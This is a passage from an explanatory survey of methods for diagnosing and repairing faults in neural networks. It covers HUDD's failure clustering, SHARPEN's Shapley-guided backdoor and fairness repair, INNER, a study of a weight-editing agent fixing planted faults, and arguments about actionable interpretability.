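Unlike PEARL, some repair methods first look for the cause of a failure, then use it to decide what to change. The extra work is worthwhile only if it leads to better repairs than easier ways of choosing what to change, such as picking at random or using a simple script.

### Sorting failures to choose new pictures

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) developed HUDD with IEE, a company that makes driver-monitoring systems, and describe it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. HUDD groups the pictures that the network gets wrong, and the pictures in each group are meant to share a cause of failure.

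To form the groups, HUDD calculates how much each neuron contributed to each wrong answer by passing the winning score backwards through the network. When the car's classifier mislabels the pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, the rider score of 2.2 consists of 1 from h₁ and 1.2 from h₂. So h₁ receives 45% of the *relevance* and h₂ receives 55%, and each divides its share in the same way among the neurons that feed it. The relevance scores for a layer form a *heatmap*. HUDD measures the distance between the heatmaps of every two failing pictures and merges similar pictures into clusters. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

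Engineers then look at a few pictures from each cluster. One of IEE's networks sorts pictures of an eye into eight directions of gaze. Some of its clusters contained eyes whose pupils were barely visible, and others contained angles close to the boundary between two labels. In another cluster the eyes looked straight ahead, which the network had no label for. More pictures of borderline angles might help with the borderline errors, but retraining can't make a network give a label it doesn't have, so the errors in that last cluster needed a different kind of repair.

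A cluster can also be useful without retraining. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) points out that each cluster describes a situation in which the network is likely to fail, so engineers can judge how often that situation will occur and how much harm it could do.

Fahmy and colleagues checked the clusters with simulated pictures, because a simulator records the settings used to make each one. They counted a cluster as explained if its pictures shared a setting likely to cause mistakes, such as an unusual head position. By this measure, they explained 13 of 15 clusters for gaze direction, 15 of 17 for head position and 8 of 14 for detecting closed eyes. In the other two head-position clusters, the faces showed white teeth, which no training picture did. The causes are plausible, but a more direct test would be to render the same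 faces with their mouths closed and see whether the errors disappeared.

For the repair, HUDD picks unlabelled pictures whose heatmaps are close to those in a cluster. The number for each cluster is

0.3 × (number of failing test pictures) × (the cluster's share of them)

The gaze network failed on 5,371 test pictures, so a cluster with a tenth of them would get about 161 new pictures. People label the new pictures, and HUDD duplicates pictures from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size. Training then continues on the old and new pictures together.

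Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two baselines that labelled the same number of new pictures but did not use the clusters to choose them:

| Network's task | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
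| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

HUDD did best on all six, but by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. On facial landmarks it gained 30.2 points, while the baseline gained 28.8 without any diagnosis, so most of the improvement came from more labelled pictures. But overall accuracy may understate what the clusters add, because HUDD gives rare kinds of failure as much weight as common ones.

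### Choosing neurons by their contribution

INNER (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*) uses a diagnosis to choose neurons rather than pictures. It estimates each neuron's contribution to the unwanted behaviour with a probe, then optimises the neurons that contribute most. Chen, Zhou and colleagues designed it to avoid two side effects of earlier repairs: uneven accuracy across classes and weaker resistance to attacks. In the comparison by You and colleagues, INNER reduced unfairness but also greatly reduced accuracy.

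SHARPEN, the method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, scores neurons with *Shapley values*, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players that comes from game theory. A player's value is the amount the player adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Suppose neuron A alone raises a label's score by 1, neuron B alone raises it by 2, and the two together raise it by 6. A adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5, and B's is 3.5. Computing exact values requires the score of every possible team, and twenty neurons can form more than a million, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, which approximates the values in one backward pass through the network.

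To remove a backdoor, SHARPEN works as follows:

1. It runs a picture containing the trigger through the attacked network and through a clean copy from before the attack, and computes the Shapley value of every activation in both.
2. It scores each layer by the average difference between the two sets of values, ignoring signs, and selects the layers with the highest scores.
3. Within those layers, it selects the neurons with the largest differences and traces them to specific weights.
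4. It searches for changes to these weights that remove the backdoor.

If a layer's three activations have values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 in the attacked network and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in the clean one, the layer's score is (0.8 + 0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.3. SHARPEN would select the first neuron but not the second, because the second contributes equally in both networks.

The search draws proposals from a normal distribution, ranks them and moves the distribution towards the best ones. It also keeps track of which weights do well when they change together, which a particle swarm doesn't. Each proposal receives a penalty:

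D = w₁ × (remaining fault / original fault) + w₂ × (accuracy lost) + w₃ × (activation distance / original distance) + w₄ × (size of change)²

The activation distance compares the repaired network's activations on faulty inputs with the original network's activations on ordinary ones. The engineer sets the four constants.

### SHARPEN's results

All changes in this table are relative to the value before repair. The backdoor rows average three kinds of attack, and the last row averages five combinations of dataset and protected attribute, such as race or age.

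| Fault | Network and data | Reduction in fault | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | −1.0% |
| Backdoor | ResNet18, traffic signs | 99.97% | +4.7% |
| Backdoor | VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 91.9% | −5.3% |
| Adversarial pictures | VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | −0.7% |
| Adversarial pictures | ResNet18, traffic signs | 99.8% | −0.4% |
| Unfairness | Small networks, income and credit data | 78.1% | −1.8% |

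The largest network was the hardest to repair. Removing one of its backdoors reduced accuracy by 11.3%, and another backdoor still worked on about 13% of pictures with the trigger. Accuracy on traffic signs probably rose because the repair undid damage from the attacks, since the backdoored networks scored 86% to 88% before repair and an ordinary network scored 99%.

SHARPEN had the best average score in each group of tests. It took about three minutes on VGG16, while CARE took eleven hours. The size of SHARPEN's lead is uncertain in some tests. For one traffic-sign network with an accuracy of 86.89%, INNER's reported relative gain is 19.86%, which would raise accuracy above 104%, an impossible value.

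The adversarial results are weaker evidence than they look. The experimenters generated adversarial pictures against the original network, used some for the repair and tested on the rest, but an attacker would generate new pictures against the repaired network. In the PatchPro experiments, such attacks on networks repaired with PRDNN nearly always succeeded.

### What a clean copy assumes

SHARPEN's backdoor repair needs a copy of the network from before the attack. An engineer who has one could usually use that copy instead of repairing the network. Repair would make sense if later training had added something worth keeping along with the backdoor. A company that downloads a network from a stranger has no clean copy. Training a separate clean network wouldn't help, because its neurons wouldn't correspond to those in the downloaded one, so comparing them one by one would mean little.

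The method needs pictures that contain the trigger as well as a clean copy of the network. Lacking these is part of what makes backdoors hard to deal with in practice. The need for a clean copy is even harder to interpret for the other faults. A network that treats groups unfairly may never have had a fair version, and the SHARPEN paper doesn't explain what replaces the clean copy in that case.

Even with a clean copy, a large difference may be an effect of the fault rather than its source. In the car's classifier, the bad weight that raised h₂ from 0.3 to 0.8 also raised h₂'s contribution to the rider score from 0.45 to 1.2, so SHARPEN would flag h₂ and try to change the weights leading into it. The bad weight may be one of these, but if it is a layer further back, SHARPEN would be changing weights that are identical in the two networks. In SHARPEN's VGG16 example, the differences were largest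 in the last two layers before the output, where the effects of any earlier change would also show up.

### Chosen neurons against random ones

Of the three methods, SHARPEN has the most direct test of whether its choice of neurons matters. The experimenters ran the same repair on the neurons with the highest scores, on random neurons and on those with the lowest scores:

| Reduction in fault | Highest scores | Random | Lowest scores |
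|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial pictures, VGG13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial unfairness, income data | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

This is good evidence that the scores find useful places to repair. The comparison is also fairer than the one that first made random attention heads look useless in Wang and Veitch's experiment, because each group of neurons had its own search for good values. But a longer search might have found a good change elsewhere, and random neurons from the same layers would have been a stricter control. On the small income network, changing random neurons removed over a third of the unfairness.

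HUDD doesn't choose neurons, so its closest equivalent to a comparison with random neurons is the comparison with pictures chosen without the clusters. Chen and colleagues report that other repair methods improved when they used the neurons INNER had found. That suggests INNER's neurons are better places to edit than the ones those methods had picked, but it doesn't show whether they are better than random ones.

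None of these tests shows whether the chosen neurons are the ones the fault affected. *BDefects4NN* (2024) allows this check for backdoors by providing 1,654 networks with labelled infected neurons. It tested six ways of locating faults and two repair techniques, and all had limited success.

### An agent that has to find the fault itself

Language models that edit a network's weights (*weight-space programming*) usually have to work out what is wrong first. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier demonstrations never compared these models with an ordinary program for the same job. In one demonstration, language models repaired a network after somebody had written noise over a few rows of a matrix. Li and colleagues planted the same kind of damage in their vision models and found that a script could recover at least 94% of the lost performance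 by setting unusually large rows to zero. In another demonstration, agents changed image classifiers on request, nearly always by editing the last layer, and the classifiers lost three to four points of accuracy.

Li and colleagues studied faults that can occur when engineers move a vision model into a new system. The new software might send colours in the wrong order, store weights back to front or misread the model's outputs. The researchers planted such faults in two image classifiers, a *segmentation* model, which labels every pixel, and an object detector. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 could read the model's weights and run the model up to 50 times on a small set of pictures, but it could not use gradients or look at the original weights. Except in the first round, the agent wasn't told whether its model had a fault. It had to give a verdict, explain any fault and submit an edit.

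The score for an edit was

recovery = (edited score − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

and a recovery of at least 0.8 counted as a repair. If a fault lowers a model's score from 78% to 58% and the edit brings it back to 76%, the recovery is 0.9.

| Test | Repaired | Faults missed | Sound models edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, agent knows there is a fault | 41 of 42 | 1 | none included |
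| Classifiers, agent doesn't know | 14 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| One classifier again, with and without extra statistics | 12 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Segmentation, first set | 15 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, harder faults | 11 of 18 | 0 | none included |
| Object detection | 7 of 15 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, unpublished weights | 8 of 9 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, new kinds of fault | 15 of 15 | 0 | none included |
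| Total | 123 of 162 | 12 | 0 of 21 |

Avoiding damage to a model matters as much as repairing it. Fine-tuning all the weights of the classifiers that were already sound on a few hundred labelled pictures lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 13 points, while no edit by the agent lowered any model's score by more than half a point.

### How the agent found faults

Many vision models contain layers that rescale activations and store the average and spread of those activations from training. The agent could measure the same statistics on new pictures and look for the first layer where they differed from the stored ones. One of the classifiers, a Vision Transformer, stores no such statistics, and the agent missed more faults there. When Li and colleagues supplied them, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty versions and missed none, compared with 4 repaired and 4 missed without them. The detector stored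 such statistics, but they didn't match its own activations, so they were little help.

In other cases the agent used a fact about how training works. One fault added 6 to the detector's constant for "background", which made the detector overlook objects. Training with cross-entropy changes the constants for all the labels at once, and the changes add up to zero. For example, if a network gives three labels probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first label is correct, the gradients for their constants are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Constants that start near zero should therefore still add up to about zero after training. Two of three agents noticed that the detector's constants added up to 6.03 and that the excess was in the background constant, so they subtracted it.

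The agent often stopped too early when a model had two faults. In 12 runs, a larger fault hid a single reversed layer, and the agent never found that layer.

### Agent against script

Before the agent ran, Li and colleagues prepared repair scripts for common faults. On the faults these scripts covered, the agent did about as well as the scripts. After the main rounds, they wrote a stronger script using what they had learned from the agent's solutions. This script repaired 30 of 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, and the agent repaired 33. The script also left models without faults unchanged.

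Li and colleagues then planted five kinds of fault that were new to both the agent and the script, such as weights with the wrong sign. The agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. They had chosen these faults because the script didn't cover them, and they acknowledge that five more rules would have been enough for the script to repair them. The agent's advantage is that nobody has to anticipate the fault. An engineer who still has the original model needs neither the agent nor the script, because comparing its weights with those of the faulty model would reveal most of these faults.

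### Why naming the fault was enough

The agent repaired the model in 115 of 124 runs after a correct diagnosis, 8 of 25 after a partly correct one, and 0 of 13 after a wrong one. When it succeeded after a partly correct diagnosis, it usually did so by switching off the damaged part or removing the larger of two faults. The gap between correct and partly correct diagnoses is more informative than the result for wrong ones, which means little by itself because in 12 of those 13 runs the agent had found no fault and so had nothing to repair.

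The diagnosis mattered so much because most of the planted faults have a known inverse, so once the agent had identified such a fault, a short calculation gave the edit. If a converter reverses the weights (1, 2, 5) into (5, 2, 1), reversing them again restores the original. Faults in the incoming pictures can be just as simple to undo. Suppose the first layer computes 3x + 1 from a pixel's brightness x, but the new system sends 1 − x instead. Changing the weight to −3 and the constant to 4 restores the layer's original output, because −3(1 − x) + 4 = 3x + 1.

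Some faults were harder to reverse. When Li and colleagues shuffled a layer's 256 input channels, the agent sometimes found the right layer but couldn't recover the order. They also reset some of the stored statistics in three detectors. The agent diagnosed all three correctly but recovered only 0.59 to 0.72 of the lost performance, because the original values came from training data it didn't have.

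A fault learned in training is usually more like the reset statistics than the reversed weights. If h₂ in the car's classifier responds to bicycles instead of riders, there may never have been correct weights to restore. The engineer knows from the diagnosis to collect pictures of people standing near bicycles, but training still has to find the new weights. Results from planted faults, including those of Nusrat and Nusrat, may therefore overstate how much a diagnosis helps with ordinary mistakes.

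Diagnoses of learned faults are also harder to get right. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a diagnosis can guide a repair reliably only if a test could prove it wrong. Many current diagnoses fall short because changing the supposed cause also changes unrelated behaviour, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. Their example is a neuron that makes a translation model choose masculine words. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and an engineer can't tell which from those examples. Removing it to stop the model from assuming that doctors are men could also damage translations of sentences that are explicitly about men.

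Interpretation has helped in some cases. A *concept bottleneck* model first predicts concepts that experts have defined, then uses them to reach its answer. One such model graded knee arthritis from X-rays, and its performance improved significantly when experts corrected the concepts it had predicted. But its designers had built it around those concepts from the start, and the concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

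### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability by its *actionability*, meaning how far its findings lead people to make different decisions. A study does well by this standard if it proposes a specific action and tests whether the action works, rather than just saying that a finding "could inform safety research".

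Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. A fair test would include simpler ways of getting the same result, such as *prompting* (giving the model written instructions). AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods of steering what language models write, and prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that for many lines of research, nobody has yet shown that interpretability beats the alternatives. Fahmy and colleagues' baselines and Li and colleagues' scripts are comparisons of the kind they ask for, and both made the benefit of a diagnosis look smaller.

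Some explanations do guide useful changes. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model. Researchers have used them to find mislabelled examples. In robot learning, they have also used them to pick out harmful demonstrations, and got the best results to date with only 33% of the original data. An engineer can act on such a diagnosis without knowing which weights are at fault.

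Orgad and colleagues also claim that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects how the model works. Wang and Veitch's successful edits to random heads are a reason for caution, but the standard includes two tests that guard against this problem. The proposed component must explain the behaviour better than alternatives do, and changing it must leave other behaviour alone. A repair that passed both tests would be much better evidence for an explanation than one that only fixed the behaviour.

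One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't want every study to have an immediate application. Their example is the idea behind ROME, that an MLP works as a store of keys and values. At first, this idea suggested no particular action. Given Hase and colleagues' results, it probably contributed more to ROME than causal tracing did, since the editing formula depends on it.
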